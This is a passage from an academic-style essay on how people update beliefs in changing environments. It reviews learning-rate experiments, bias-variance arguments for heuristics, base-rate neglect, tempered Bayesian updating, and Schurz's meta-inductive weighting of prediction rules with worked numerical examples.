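In the experiment by Nassar and colleagues, which Nassar's thesis reprints, 28 people predicted the next number in a series. The mean of the series jumped about once every 25 trials, and the amount of noise differed from one block of 200 trials to the next. After each number, participants moved their prediction part of the way towards it, and the fraction they moved was their learning rate. They gave more weight to a number when it surprised them more, and less when they had already seen many similar ones, as the model prescribes. Some participants reacted strongly to almost every number and others ignored most of them, which Nassar and colleagues attribute to different expectations about how often the mean would change. In a later experiment in the thesis, something irrelevant to the task that made people's pupils widen also changed their learning rates.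 So people's adjustments resemble Bayesian inference, but they also depend on things other than evidence.

Glaze and colleagues tested the two-hypothesis rule on 48 people, who had to judge which of two triangles on a screen was the source of a star that appeared near them. The probability that the source switched ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across blocks of trials. Nobody told the participants these hazard rates, so Glaze and colleagues used the participants' choices to infer the rates they assumed. When the true rate rose by 0.1, the assumed rate typically rose by only about 0.04. People therefore expected too much change in stable blocks and too little in unstable ones. In a second task, 13 people watched moving dots that reversed direction either once every ten seconds on average or twice a second, and they made the same two mistakes.

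Other evidence also suggests that people expect too much change. Wilson and colleagues fitted several models to the predictions of 30 people in a number task where the hazard rate was never above 0.1. In their corrected results, the model of Nassar and colleagues fitted best with an average assumed hazard rate of 0.45. A fitted rate can also reflect other habits, such as a general preference for recent information, so we shouldn't take the figure literally. But *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* (2018) likewise describes people as assuming by default that the world changes abruptly, even when it is stable. Glaze and colleagues suggest that their participants may have thought perfect stability unlikely from the start. If they learned this from everyday life, their assumption suited most of their environments but not the laboratory.

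All these experiments involved abrupt changes. *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* (Foucault, Weber and Hunt, 2026), a preprint that the journal *eLife* published with its reviews, compared abrupt changes with gradual drift. In a computer game, participants turned a paddle around a ring to catch beams from a star. For 30 people, the average direction of the beams had a 1 in 16 chance of jumping on each trial, and for another 30 it drifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. In both versions, the standard deviation of the beams' directions occasionally switched between 10 and 30 degrees. Everyone played 15 blocks of 100 trials.

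If the spread were known and fixed, the formula for a drifting quantity would give ideal learning rates of 0.75 for the narrow spread and 0.39 for the wide one, whatever the size of the error. In the version with jumps, the ideal rate should be low after small errors and close to 1 after large ones. People's learning rates roughly followed this pattern, rising steeply with the size of the error when the direction jumped and staying much flatter when it drifted. All 30 people in the jump version behaved more like a Bayesian who expects jumps than one who expects drift, compared with three of the 30 in the drift version.

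Participants could also choose between a narrow paddle, which earned more points for a catch, and a wide one, which missed less often. When the spread of the beams increased, they switched to the wide paddle and mostly kept using it, for about ten trials on average. After the direction jumped, they used the wide paddle more often for only about two trials. They could apparently distinguish an increase in spread from a change in direction, even though both produce large errors at first.

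The reviewers questioned how much can be concluded from the learning rates. People often left the paddle where it was after a small error. One reviewer noted that in the version with jumps, they moved it on only about 20% of the trials with the smallest errors. Foucault and colleagues had built a similar reluctance to move into their Bayesian models. The reviewer pointed out that an ordinary delta rule with a fixed rate might produce the same pattern if it included this reluctance, because trials without movement count as a learning rate of zero and are most common when errors are small. The preprint did not test such a rule. Other reviewers objected that the preprint did not fit the models to individual participants, some of whom may have mixed the two strategies, and that some claims lacked statistical support. Foucault and colleagues have promised to add the missing comparison, individual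 fits and further tests.

The point about reluctance is serious for small errors. It seems less damaging to the difference between the two groups, because when Foucault and colleagues left out the trials without movement, learning rates still rose more steeply with the error in the version with jumps. But the participants had not worked out for themselves how the direction would change. Before the game, Foucault and colleagues told one group that it would change abruptly from time to time and the other that it would change gradually, then checked with a quiz that they had understood.

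## When does ignoring or distorting evidence help?

In a changing world, it makes sense to discount old observations because they go out of date. Some psychologists also defend people who ignore or distort current evidence. Their best argument is a statistical one about small samples.

### Bias and variance

Suppose someone tosses a coin five times and wants to estimate its probability of landing heads. She could use the frequency of heads, or she could add one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to her record, which gives (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2). If all five tosses land heads, the first estimate is 1 and the second is 6/7, or about 0.86.

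To compare the two methods, imagine that many people each toss the same coin five times. A method's bias is the difference between the average of their estimates and the truth. Its variance is the average squared distance of their estimates from that average. Then

mean squared error = bias² + variance

If the probability of heads is p, the frequency has no bias and a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ 5. The adjusted estimate has a bias of (1 − 2p) ÷ 7 and a variance of 5p(1 − p) ÷ 49. For two coins, this gives:

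| Probability of heads | Method | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Frequency | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | Adjusted | 0 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | Frequency | 0 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| 0.95 | Adjusted | 0.0165 | 0.0048 | 0.021 |

The imaginary tosses pull every estimate towards one half, so the estimates vary less. This helps with the fair coin because the pull is towards the truth. With the coin that nearly always lands heads, the estimates are pulled away from the truth, which adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing variance. The adjusted estimate has the smaller error if the probability of heads is between about 0.13 and 0.87. The choice of estimate matters less with more data. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the error is 0.0025 without the imaginary tosses and 0.0024 with them.

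Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use this decomposition to explain how a method that ignores information can make better predictions. They fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Polynomials of higher degree fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple one, of degree 4, best predicted the other days. They then invented a climate whose true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the latter could match the true curve. The degree-10 polynomial followed the noise in each sample, so its variance was high. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that simple methods should do well when observations are few and noisy.

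They also compared two versions of the heuristic that decides by the first cue that distinguishes the options. The simple version ranks each cue by its own record, while the laborious one also considers how the cues overlap. The simple version predicted better in an artificial environment where every cue was as closely correlated with the answer as possible. It predicted worse in one where the cues were unrelated to each other, although mathematicians had proved that it has no bias there. Variance explained almost all of the difference in both environments, so we can't tell from a proof that a method is unbiased whether it will predict better than another.

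### The Bayesian reply

If a Bayesian begins with equal credence in every probability of heads from 0 to 1, the average of her credences after the tosses is the adjusted estimate, (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2). If the environment's coins really are spread evenly over that range, no method has a smaller average error. The adjusted estimate uses all the tosses but gives them less than full weight, and its average error is 0.024, compared with 0.033 for the frequency and 0.083 for ignoring the tosses and always answering one half.

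Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, prove that two heuristics are limiting cases of Bayesian methods. The first is tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and ignores how reliable they are. A certain Bayesian method becomes tallying as its prior grows infinitely strong, until the data can no longer affect how it weights the cues. With an extremely weak prior, the same method is close to ordinary regression. The second heuristic, which stops at the first useful cue, is the limit of another such method. On 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to test heuristics, a prior of intermediate strength always predicted best. Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is never the best solution, provided that the Bayesian model is correctly specified.

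This is a strong reply to the idea that simplicity is valuable in itself. But Parpart and colleagues chose the prior's strength by comparing how well different strengths predicted the test cases, and a reasoner who had to fix the strength in advance might have missed the best value. They also allow that intermediate methods may be intractable for a brain, in which case heuristics would efficiently approximate them. The condition about correct specification also matters. If every coin in the environment lands heads 95% of the time, a Bayesian with evenly spread priors does worse than someone who uses the raw frequency. Both sides can agree that a method does well on small samples when its built-in expectations suit the environment.

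### Neglecting base rates

Ignoring the base rate, which is how common an event is before any evidence about the particular case, can help when the known rate is out of date. Suppose that one feverish child in ten normally has measles, and that a nurse's quick check is right for 80% of children with measles and 80% of those without. If the check is positive, Bayes' rule gives measles a credence of 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31. Someone who ignores the base rate gives it 0.8. But if an outbreak has raised the share of feverish children with measles to one half without the nurse knowing, 0.8 is correct.

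Todd and Goodie, in *Testing the Ecological Rationality of Base Rate Neglect*, simulated creatures that each made 10,000 predictions. Each time, a creature saw one of two cues and predicted which of two events would follow. The base rate and the accuracy of the cues were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the simulation redrew each of them at its own regular interval of between 10 and 5,000 events. This gave 36 environments. Four of the strategies relied on a memory in which an observation lost half its weight after 100 further events. The fifth was a small network that learned by a form of the delta rule. These were the shares of correct predictions:

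| Strategy | All environments | Base rates change at least ten times as often | Cue accuracies change at least ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| Cue alone | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Cue, adjusted slightly for the base rate | 69% | 73% | 66% |
| Base rate alone | 66% | 59% | 72% |
| Network | 68% | 65% | 70% |

Where base rates changed quickly, neglecting them lowered accuracy by only two percentage points compared with Bayes' rule. In this set-up, Bayes' rule amounts to following either the cue or the base rate, whichever is further from one half. A creature that always knew both current values would be right 83% of the time using Bayes' rule and 75% of the time using the cue alone. But if the base rate changes every 10 or 50 events, the creature's memory mixes many old values, and its estimate of the base rate stays near one half. Bayes' rule then mostly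 follows the cue too, so neglecting the base rate does little harm.

In one of the most changeable environments, where both values changed every 50 events, the network predicted better than the Bayesian strategy. Todd and Goodie infer that even the standard of rationality must depend on the environment. A simpler explanation is that this Bayesian strategy is built on a false assumption about how fast the environment changes.

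Todd and Goodie argue that base rates usually change more often than cue accuracies do. Measles comes and goes, but red spots remain a good sign of it, and pregnancy tests work equally well in countries with different birth rates. These examples are plausible, but they don't show how often each kind of environment occurs. Todd and Goodie also give an opposite example, in which a signal may quickly become unreliable because its sender and receiver have different interests.

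### Learning more from good news than from bad

Some people learn at different speeds from good and bad outcomes. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* cites several studies in which humans and some animals gave more weight to outcomes better than expected. The delta rule for such a learner has one learning rate, a, for outcomes better than expected and another, b, for outcomes worse than expected.

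Suppose that a slot machine pays £1 with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, and that the learner's estimate of its value is V. A win raises the estimate by a × (1 − V), and a loss lowers it by b × V. In the long run, the estimate settles around the value where the average rise equals the average fall:

p × a × (1 − V) = (1 − p) × b × V

which gives

V = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

If the two rates are equal, V is p, the correct value. These are the long-run estimates for four machines when one rate is four times the other:

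| Probability of a win | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Higher rate for good news | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Higher rate for bad news | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The optimistic learner overestimates every machine, but the gap between the two poor machines has nearly doubled, from 0.10 to 0.19. The gap between the two good machines has shrunk to 0.03. The pessimistic learner shows the opposite pattern. So optimism seems to suit places where rewards are rare, and pessimism places where they are common.

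A wider gap only helps someone who doesn't reliably choose the higher estimate. Psychologists often assume that people choose the better-looking option with a probability that rises with the gap, for example 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × gap)). By this formula, a learner with equal rates picks the better of the two poor machines 73% of the time, and the optimist 87%. The optimist picks the better of the two good machines 58% of the time. But the learner with equal rates could reach 88% with the poor machines by responding twice as strongly to the gap. The optimist also has no better information about the machines, because if both learners use small rates and forget old outcomes equally fast, the random fluctuations in her estimates grow in about the same proportion as the gap. Her optimism makes up for erratic choices, much as the explanation bonus made up for a badly set threshold in Douven's hospital.

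It can also lead her to the wrong choice. If she can have 50p for certain or play a machine that pays £1 with probability 0.3, she values the machine at 63p and plays it. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes an experiment by Niv and colleagues that fits this pattern. People who learned faster from bad news avoided risks, and those who learned faster from good news took them. Caze and Van Der Meer (2010), in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, suggest that models of this kind could also help explain loss aversion and people's general optimism.

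The best pair of rates also depends on how often the environment changes. In simulations for *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, agents in a stable environment tended to earn more if they learned slowly from bad news. In a volatile environment, they earned more if they learned quickly, especially from bad news. This is probably because an agent that dismisses a run of disappointments will stay too long with a good option that has turned bad.

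All these rules update estimates of value, not credences. An estimate of 50p doesn't measure how sure the learner is of any hypothesis about the machine, so the results don't directly support giving extra weight to welcome evidence when updating credences.

### Choosing evidence that agrees with you

The term "confirmation bias" is also used for seeking evidence that is likely to support what one already believes. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026), Brody, Friston and colleagues argue that this can be the best way to avoid error. They represent sources of evidence with the mathematics of quantum theory. As a person becomes more confident of one of two hypotheses, the source that minimises her chance of ending up with the wrong one moves closer to the hypothesis she favours. She then updates correctly on the evidence it provides.

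Ordinary probability is enough to produce a similar effect. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.8 that energy prices will rise. A neutral newspaper predicts correctly 75% of the time, whether prices rise or fall. Even if it predicts a fall, her credence in a rise is still 0.57, so reading it can't change her forecast, and she is wrong 20% of the time. A second newspaper leans towards predicting rises. It predicts a rise every time prices are going to rise, and half the time when they are going to fall. If it predicts a fall, she can be certain of one. Reading this newspaper halves her error rate to 10%.

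But the reader has to allow for the newspaper's slant. When it predicts a rise, her credence should go from 0.8 to 0.89, whereas it would go to 0.92 if she mistook the paper for the neutral one. The example therefore supports a biased choice of what to read, but not biased updating. Brody and colleagues also mention simulations by Bergerot and others in which moderate confirmation bias sometimes helped groups make decisions, depending on how scarce resources were.

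### Reacting too little

Bayesians who know the right likelihoods should give them full weight, but people often have the wrong ones. Suppose a driver thinks a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. Four independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, say it is open. Each report multiplies the odds that it is open by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. After four reports, the odds are 5.1 to 1, and her credence is 0.84.

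Now suppose that each report reaches her twice, once from the witness and once through a friend, and that she takes all eight for independent reports. The odds become 25.6 to 1, and her credence rises to 0.96. She can repair the mistake by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, which statisticians call tempering:

new credence in H is proportional to P(H) × P(E | H)^η

With η = 0.5, eight reports count as four, and her credence is 0.84 again. But if the eight witnesses really were independent, her credence should be 0.96, and tempering would leave it at 0.84. The rule that did best in the simulated stock market made the opposite error by counting its evidence twice.

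Tempering can also help when none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. Imagine someone who thinks that a coin must land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and gives each a credence of 1/2. After ten tosses, she forecasts the next one by averaging the two hypotheses according to her credences. The table gives the average squared distance between her forecast and the coin's real probability of heads:

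| Power on the likelihood | The coin is fair | The coin is the 0.8 kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.059 | 0.0046 |
| 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.0055 |
| 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.036 |

If the coin is fair, the best forecast is 0.5, which she gets by staying evenly divided between her two false hypotheses. Bayes' rule soon pushes her towards one of them. After six heads and four tails, her credence in the 0.8 coin is already 0.94. Tempering keeps her undecided for longer, which does harm if one of her hypotheses is true. It also only delays the problem, because after enough tosses the numbers of heads and tails will usually differ by enough to make her confident anyway. Adding the fair coin to her hypotheses would work better, if she thought of it.

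Tempering doesn't change a likelihood of zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A reasoner who draws a single white ball still rules out an urn of only black balls, however strongly she tempers her likelihoods.

### The cost of changing one's mind

Tempering can also come from limits on computation. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, imagine a reasoner who wants to end up close to the Bayesian answer but pays a cost for moving away from her prior. They measure both distances by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. She chooses the credences that minimise

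distance from the Bayesian answer + λ × distance from the prior

where λ is the price of changing her beliefs. The solution is a weighted geometric average of the prior and the Bayesian answer. The prior is also a factor in the Bayesian answer, so it keeps its full weight in the average, and only the likelihood loses some:

new credence in H is proportional to P(H) × P(E | H)^(1 ÷ (1 + λ))

This is Bayes' rule when λ is 0, and the power falls to 0.5 when λ is 1. With λ at 1, her credences after a first head at the mint with three kinds of coin are 0.218, 0.345 and 0.437, close to those of the half-step rule. If she starts with equal credences, she needs twice as much evidence as a Bayesian to reach a given level of confidence. The delay may be acceptable if she has plenty of time, but it could be fatal for a patient in intensive care.

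Experiments in which people guess the contents of a bag from a few draws support the general pattern. Zhu and colleagues pooled regressions from earlier articles and estimated that people give the likelihoods a weight of 0.47 and the prior a weight of 0.90, whereas Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1. Their own analysis of data from four of the articles gives 0.33 and 0.95. People also gave the evidence less weight when it was more informative, as the model predicts if people have a fixed budget for changing their beliefs.

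The margin of error for the pooled weight on the prior excludes 1, though, which is a problem for the model. Base-rate neglect would lower this weight, but the penalty for changing beliefs would not. Lin, Zhu and Sanborn say in *Bias in Belief Updating* that neither simple heuristics nor random-sampling models seem to fully explain people's departures from Bayes' rule.

It is also unclear what the cost represents, because working out the tempered answer exactly takes at least as much arithmetic as Bayes' rule, so it saves no effort. The formula makes more sense as a description of where someone ends up if she starts from her prior, moves towards the Bayesian answer by a series of approximations, and stops early. Zhu and colleagues expect many approximate methods to behave like their model, as long as more computation leads to more change in belief.

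### Environments chosen afterwards

A critic could object that these defences are too easy to make. If people react too strongly to a cue, a theorist can say that they are used to unstable base rates, and if they react too weakly, that they are used to repeated reports or demanding computation. Almost any response would suit some environment, just as some joint prior would make it Bayesian.

Gigerenzer and Brighton similarly criticize rival psychologists for using "representativeness", a tendency to judge by similarity, to explain opposite expectations. After several reds at roulette, some people expect black, but after several successful shots, they expect a basketball player to score again. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that a label that fits opposite results explains neither, and they insist on models that make testable predictions. Anyone who calls a bias adaptive should meet the same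 standard by describing the environment independently of the bias and predicting when the bias will disappear.

Some of the evidence at least partly meets it. Todd and Goodie discuss experiments by Goodie and Edmund Fantino in which people predicted whether a blue or a green rectangle would appear. People neglected the base rates when the cue was also a colour, or the name of one, but not when it was a horizontal or vertical line. This makes sense if people have learned from experience that matching colours and colour names are reliable cues, but have no such expectation about lines. People in the colour task also began to take account of base rates over 1,600 predictions. The experiments came before Todd and Goodie's simulation, so their results were not predictions of the simulation, but they do show that neglect depends on the kind of cue and on experience.

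*Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* reports a more direct test. The researchers changed the volatility of good and bad outcomes separately to vary how informative each was, and people learned more from whichever was more informative. But Brody and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Samuel Gershman as evidence that people don't always adjust their bias to the pattern of rewards.

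The same problem arises when a theorist can choose the reasoner's limits freely. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has argued that some human belief change goes directly against Bayes' rule. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, replies that a Bayesian system with suitable limits could produce this behaviour. Testing such an explanation requires evidence of the limits beyond the behaviour they are supposed to explain. For example, we could test a prediction that the behaviour will weaken when people have more time or a simpler task.

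## Can a reasoner learn which rule suits its environment?

A theorist who knows how an environment works can often calculate which rule will do best there, but a reasoner usually has to pick a rule without that knowledge. She can try to recognise what kind of environment she is in, or keep track of which rule is working.

Both ideas appear in psychology. Earlier theories held that people learn which decision strategy works best on average. Lieder and Griffiths (2015), in *Model-Based Strategy Selection Learning*, proposed that people learn how well each strategy works on each kind of problem. Either idea could explain how people adapt when all the problems are of one type, but only the second could also explain how they handle a mixture of problems and switch strategies when the situation changes. Recognizing the kind of problem is therefore more flexible, but the reasoner has to know which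 features matter. Keeping a record of how well each strategy has worked requires less of the reasoner, and mathematicians have proved how well this method works.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses their theorem to answer David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that we can't justify expecting past patterns to continue, because our only evidence that such expectations succeed is that they have succeeded in the past. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, accepts that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed. But he argues that a reasoner who learns in a suitable way from the track records of different prediction methods will, in the long run, do at least as well as the best method available to her. He calls this kind of learning meta-induction. The methods can be updating rules, heuristics or even a clairvoyant's hunches.

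### Weighting rules by their record

A reasoner who follows whichever rule has done best so far can do much worse than any one of them. Suppose one rule always forecasts rain with certainty, another always forecasts a dry day, and the reasoner follows the first when they are tied. If dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, she is wrong every day even though each rule is right half the time.

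A safer method is to average the forecasts, giving more weight to rules with better records. Suppose that every evening, three rules each give a probability of rain. The loss of a forecast is its squared error, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. The rules start with equal weights. After each day, the reasoner multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The number η, here 1.48, determines how strongly losses affect the weights.

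| Day | Cautious rule | Bold rule | Contrary rule | Weights | Weighted average | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60 | Rain | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.35, 0.44, 0.21 | 0.60 | Rain | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.36, 0.53, 0.11 | 0.33 | Dry | 0.106 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.34, 0.60, 0.06 | 0.55 | Dry | 0.307 |

On the first day it rains, so the three rules have losses of 0.16, 0.01 and 0.49. The reasoner multiplies their weights by 0.79, 0.99 and 0.48, then rescales them to 0.35, 0.44 and 0.21. She uses the new weights to average the forecasts for the second day, and repeats the process each day. By the fourth day the contrary rule has almost no influence.

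Her total loss is 0.73, compared with 0.45 for the bold rule, 0.73 for the cautious rule and 1.78 for the contrary rule. Her regret is her total loss minus the best rule's, so it is 0.73 − 0.45 = 0.28.

This method also works when the weather alternates. With a small η, the two weights stay near one half, so she gives rain a probability of about one half every day. Her average loss is about 0.26, compared with 0.5 for each of the two rules and 1 for someone who follows the leader.

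### A guarantee without assumptions

With N rules and T rounds, and a suitable η, the reasoner's total regret is at most

√((T ÷ 2) × ln N)

For four rules and 1,000 rounds, the limit on total regret is √(500 × 1.386), or about 26, which is 0.026 a round. For 10,000 rounds, the limit is 83 in total but only 0.008 a round. For three rules over four days, it is 1.48, or 0.37 a day, so the theorem guarantees little over short runs.

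The losses must lie between 0 and 1. They must also be convex, which means the loss of an average of two forecasts is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error meets this condition. If it rains, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 have losses that average 0.25, while their average, 0.6, has a loss of 0.16.

The theorem requires nothing else of the environment. To see why, let each rule's raw weight be its weight before any rescaling, e^(−η × total loss), and let S be the sum of the raw weights. S starts at N. If the reasoner has a large loss in some round, the rules with most of the weight must have done badly, so S shrinks a lot. More exactly, if her loss is l, then S is multiplied by at most e^(−ηl + η²/8), whatever the outcome was. But S can never fall below the raw weight of the best rule alone. She therefore can't go on doing badly while one of her rules does well. Comparing the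 two limits on S after T rounds gives

regret ≤ (ln N) ÷ η + η × T ÷ 8

The right-hand side is smallest when η is √(8 × ln N ÷ T), where it equals the bound above. To choose this η, she must know the number of rounds, T, in advance. Schurz uses a version that lowers η over time. Its bound is weaker, at 1.77 × √(ln N ÷ T) a round, or 0.066 in the example with four rules.

This method is closely related to Bayes' rule. Suppose the loss of a forecast is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened. If η is 1, multiplying a weight by e^(−loss) multiplies it by p, the likelihood, so the reasoner is using Bayes' rule with forecasting rules in place of hypotheses. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note that on this measure her regret is at most ln N, however many rounds there are, which for four rules is 1.39 in total.

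The choice of loss matters when none of the hypotheses is true. The Bayesian in the earlier example thought that either all the balls in an urn were black or half were, when in fact nine tenths were, and her average squared error was 0.25 after the first white ball. If she instead treats the two hypotheses as rules and weights them by squared error, a white ball adds only 1 to the total loss of the rule that always forecasts black. That rule's total loss is about 100 over 1,000 draws, so hers will be at most about 119, compared with about 250 if she updates as a Bayesian.

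The theorem limits her loss only relative to the losses of the rules she has. If the best of four rules has an average loss of 0.4, hers may be as high as 0.426, although anyone could get 0.25 by forecasting one half every day. Adding that forecast as a fifth rule limits her average loss to about 0.28. Schurz likewise says that meta-induction needs competent methods to work on, and that it is always reasonable to look for better ones.

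She also needs to be able to average the rules' recommendations, which a doctor who must either treat a patient or wait can't do. The doctor could pick a rule at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, but the bound then applies to her expected loss, and only if the outcomes don't depend on her random choices. Schurz considers this restriction unacceptable in an answer to Hume. He instead proposes a group of forecasters who divide their yes-or-no predictions in proportion to the weights, which bounds the group's average loss.

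### When the best rule changes

So far the standard of comparison has been the best single rule over the whole period. This is a low standard if one rule is best in the first half and another in the second. Suppose the first rule loses 0.1 a round and the second loses 0.4, and these rates swap after 500 rounds. The second rule's total loss is then 150 higher than the first's, and the totals take another 500 rounds to become equal. Until then the second rule has less weight than the first, although it now performs much better.

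Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with a method called fixed share. After updating the weights, the reasoner takes a small share, α, of each rule's weight and divides it equally among the other rules. No rule's weight can then fall so low that it takes hundreds of rounds to recover. If α is 0.01 and η is 1, the second rule still has about 4% of the weight when the swap comes, and it overtakes the first rule after ten rounds. Keeping that 4% on the worse rule adds at most 0.011 to the reasoner's loss each round while the environment stays the same.

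For two rules, this is the same adjustment that Glaze and colleagues' observer makes for the chance that someone has swapped the coin, with α as the hazard rate. The difficulty is also the same, because the reasoner has to choose α without knowing how often the best rule will change.

Fixed share also saves a great deal of computation. With four rules, 1,000 rounds and exactly three switches, there are about 18 billion sequences of rules. If the reasoner could treat every sequence as a separate rule, the bound on her regret relative to the best sequence would be about 109. Fixed share comes close to this bound with only four weights, provided that α suits the number of switches. For losses of at most 1, Herbster and Warmuth's bound on the extra loss depends on the number of rules, the number of switches and the loss of the best sequence, but not on the number of rounds.

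### Tests on real data

A method with a good long-run guarantee could still be slow to learn. In *Attractivity Weighting*, Thorn and Schurz looked for such a delay in 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to test heuristics, on subjects such as city populations, house prices and the fertility of fish. Each method had to judge from several cues which of two objects had the higher value. For each data set, they put the pairs in random order 1,000 times and let every method learn as it went.

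Their method, attractivity weighting, is related to the one in the rain example. A cue's weight is the amount by which its average score exceeds the reasoner's own, or zero if it doesn't. They compared it with take-the-best, a heuristic that uses the most reliable cue that distinguishes the two objects. Take-the-best usually scored slightly higher, but its average lead never exceeded 0.01 except in four of the data sets. The two methods made the same prediction 98% of the time. Attractivity weighting looked up 2.5 cues on average, compared with 2.3 for take-the-best and 7.3 for multiple regression.

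This suggests that the guarantee has little downside, at least in these data. But the pairs came in random order from a fixed set, so the most reliable cue never changed, and the results can't show how well the method works when it does. No cue became less reliable because people relied on it, either. Thorn and Schurz give examples where this happens. If everyone goes to the fishing ground with the best past catches, for instance, they all catch little. Any method that follows one favourite cue can fail in such environments, and the guarantee is most valuable there.

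The bound compares the reasoner with single cues, and a combination of cues may do better than any of them. Schurz and Thorn (2016), in *The Revenge of Ecological Rationality*, found environments in which attractivity weighting did worse than Franklin's rule, which weights each cue by its reliability. Thorn and Schurz therefore tried a version of attractivity weighting that could also draw on Franklin's rule, regression and a rule that counts all cues equally. Its average score soon approached that of the best method, usually regression, but it had to look up an average of 7.1 cues.

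Schurz and Thorn also advise a reasoner who thinks she knows which rule suits her environment to add that rule to the others and keep weighting them all. If she is right, the rule will soon dominate the average. She is still protected if she is wrong, and adding a fifth rule raises the bound over 1,000 rounds only from 26 to 28. Research on which rule fits which environment is therefore still useful, because it helps a reasoner choose which rules to include.

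### Too many rules

Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?*, proves that meta-induction no longer works if there are infinitely many rival predictors. A finite example shows why. Ten days can have 1,024 patterns of wet and dry. If a reasoner has one rule for each pattern, exactly one rule will be right every day, but she can't use the rules' records to predict the next day, because half of the rules that are still perfect always predict rain and the other half predict a dry day. Measured by absolute error, the bound on her regret is 5.9, which is useless because she could keep her loss to 5 by forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day. A longer period doesn't help if the number of rules doubles with every extra day.

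Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz's argument also has to allow for a growing pool of rules. People keep inventing new methods, and a proof about the current pool doesn't cover rules added later.

Schurz replies that people can only follow a finite number of methods, and that his long-run theorem still holds if the pool of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. Even with a fixed pool of a million rules, the regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 0.083 a round. Arnold's objection therefore matters little to someone choosing among a handful of updating rules.

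A more troublesome kind of rule copies the current leader until tonight and does the opposite from tomorrow, so its record so far is the same as the leader's. Tomoji Shogenji has raised this problem, a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, against Schurz. Schurz answers that nobody has used such rules, and that the reasoner need not track them separately anyway. By tracking the basic rules, she can do about as well as any combination that switches between them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

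Other critics accept the theorem but question what Schurz builds on it. He argues that because inductive methods have had the best record so far, meta-induction justifies us in continuing to use them. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, is unconvinced by this step. *The meta-inductive justification of induction* (2020), a longer assessment with the same main title as Sterkenburg's article, finds that the argument comes remarkably close to justifying induction but has to assume that there is such a thing as the inductive method, with a record of success. This matters for choosing an updating rule because the theorem covers the weighted average, not the rule that currently leads. That rule may start to do badly, and the average will then move away from it only as its losses build up.

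Schurz also has to explain how meta-induction can be better than other methods if, by Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, all methods do equally well on a uniform average over possible histories. He answers that in the long run meta-induction beats many rivals in some histories and never loses to them. This advantage does not affect the uniform average, which gives zero total probability to the infinite histories in which meta-induction beats them, even though there are uncountably many. He concedes that meta-induction has a small regret in the short run, but thinks this is acceptable for a method that does well in regular environments and avoids heavy losses in irregular ones. Wolpert also imagines a rival that uses the same records in the opposite way, and points out that for every prior that favours meta-induction, another favours the rival. Schurz replies that a reasoner who can see the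 rival's forecasts can add it to her pool.

### Feedback and starting weights

To update the weights, the reasoner has to know what happened in each round and what every rule would have forecast. This is easy with tomorrow's weather. It is harder for a doctor, who sees how her patient responds to the treatment she chose but not how the patient would have responded to another. She has to try apparently inferior treatments occasionally to learn about them, and the short-run guarantee is then somewhat weaker.

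Someone who picks up a coin from the mint can score each rule's forecast of the next toss, but she can't score the rule's credences about which kind of coin she has until somebody tells her. A rule that forecasts tosses well may not be the one that most quickly becomes confident of the right hypothesis.

Feedback can also be too scarce to separate rules that are nearly equal. In Douven's hospital, EXPL saved 14 more patients per 10,000 than Popper's rule, a difference of 0.0014 per patient. With four rules, even if the doctor could see what would have happened under each, the bound on her average regret per patient would not fall to that level until she had treated about 350,000 patients. She might benefit from the difference sooner, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

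Simulations are an attractive substitute because they provide as much feedback as anyone wants. But the results show how well the rules did in the test environment, not necessarily how well they would do elsewhere. *Ecological Rationality in Structured Environments* makes a similar point about professors who take a test. Their scores represent their general performance only if the questions are a representative sample.

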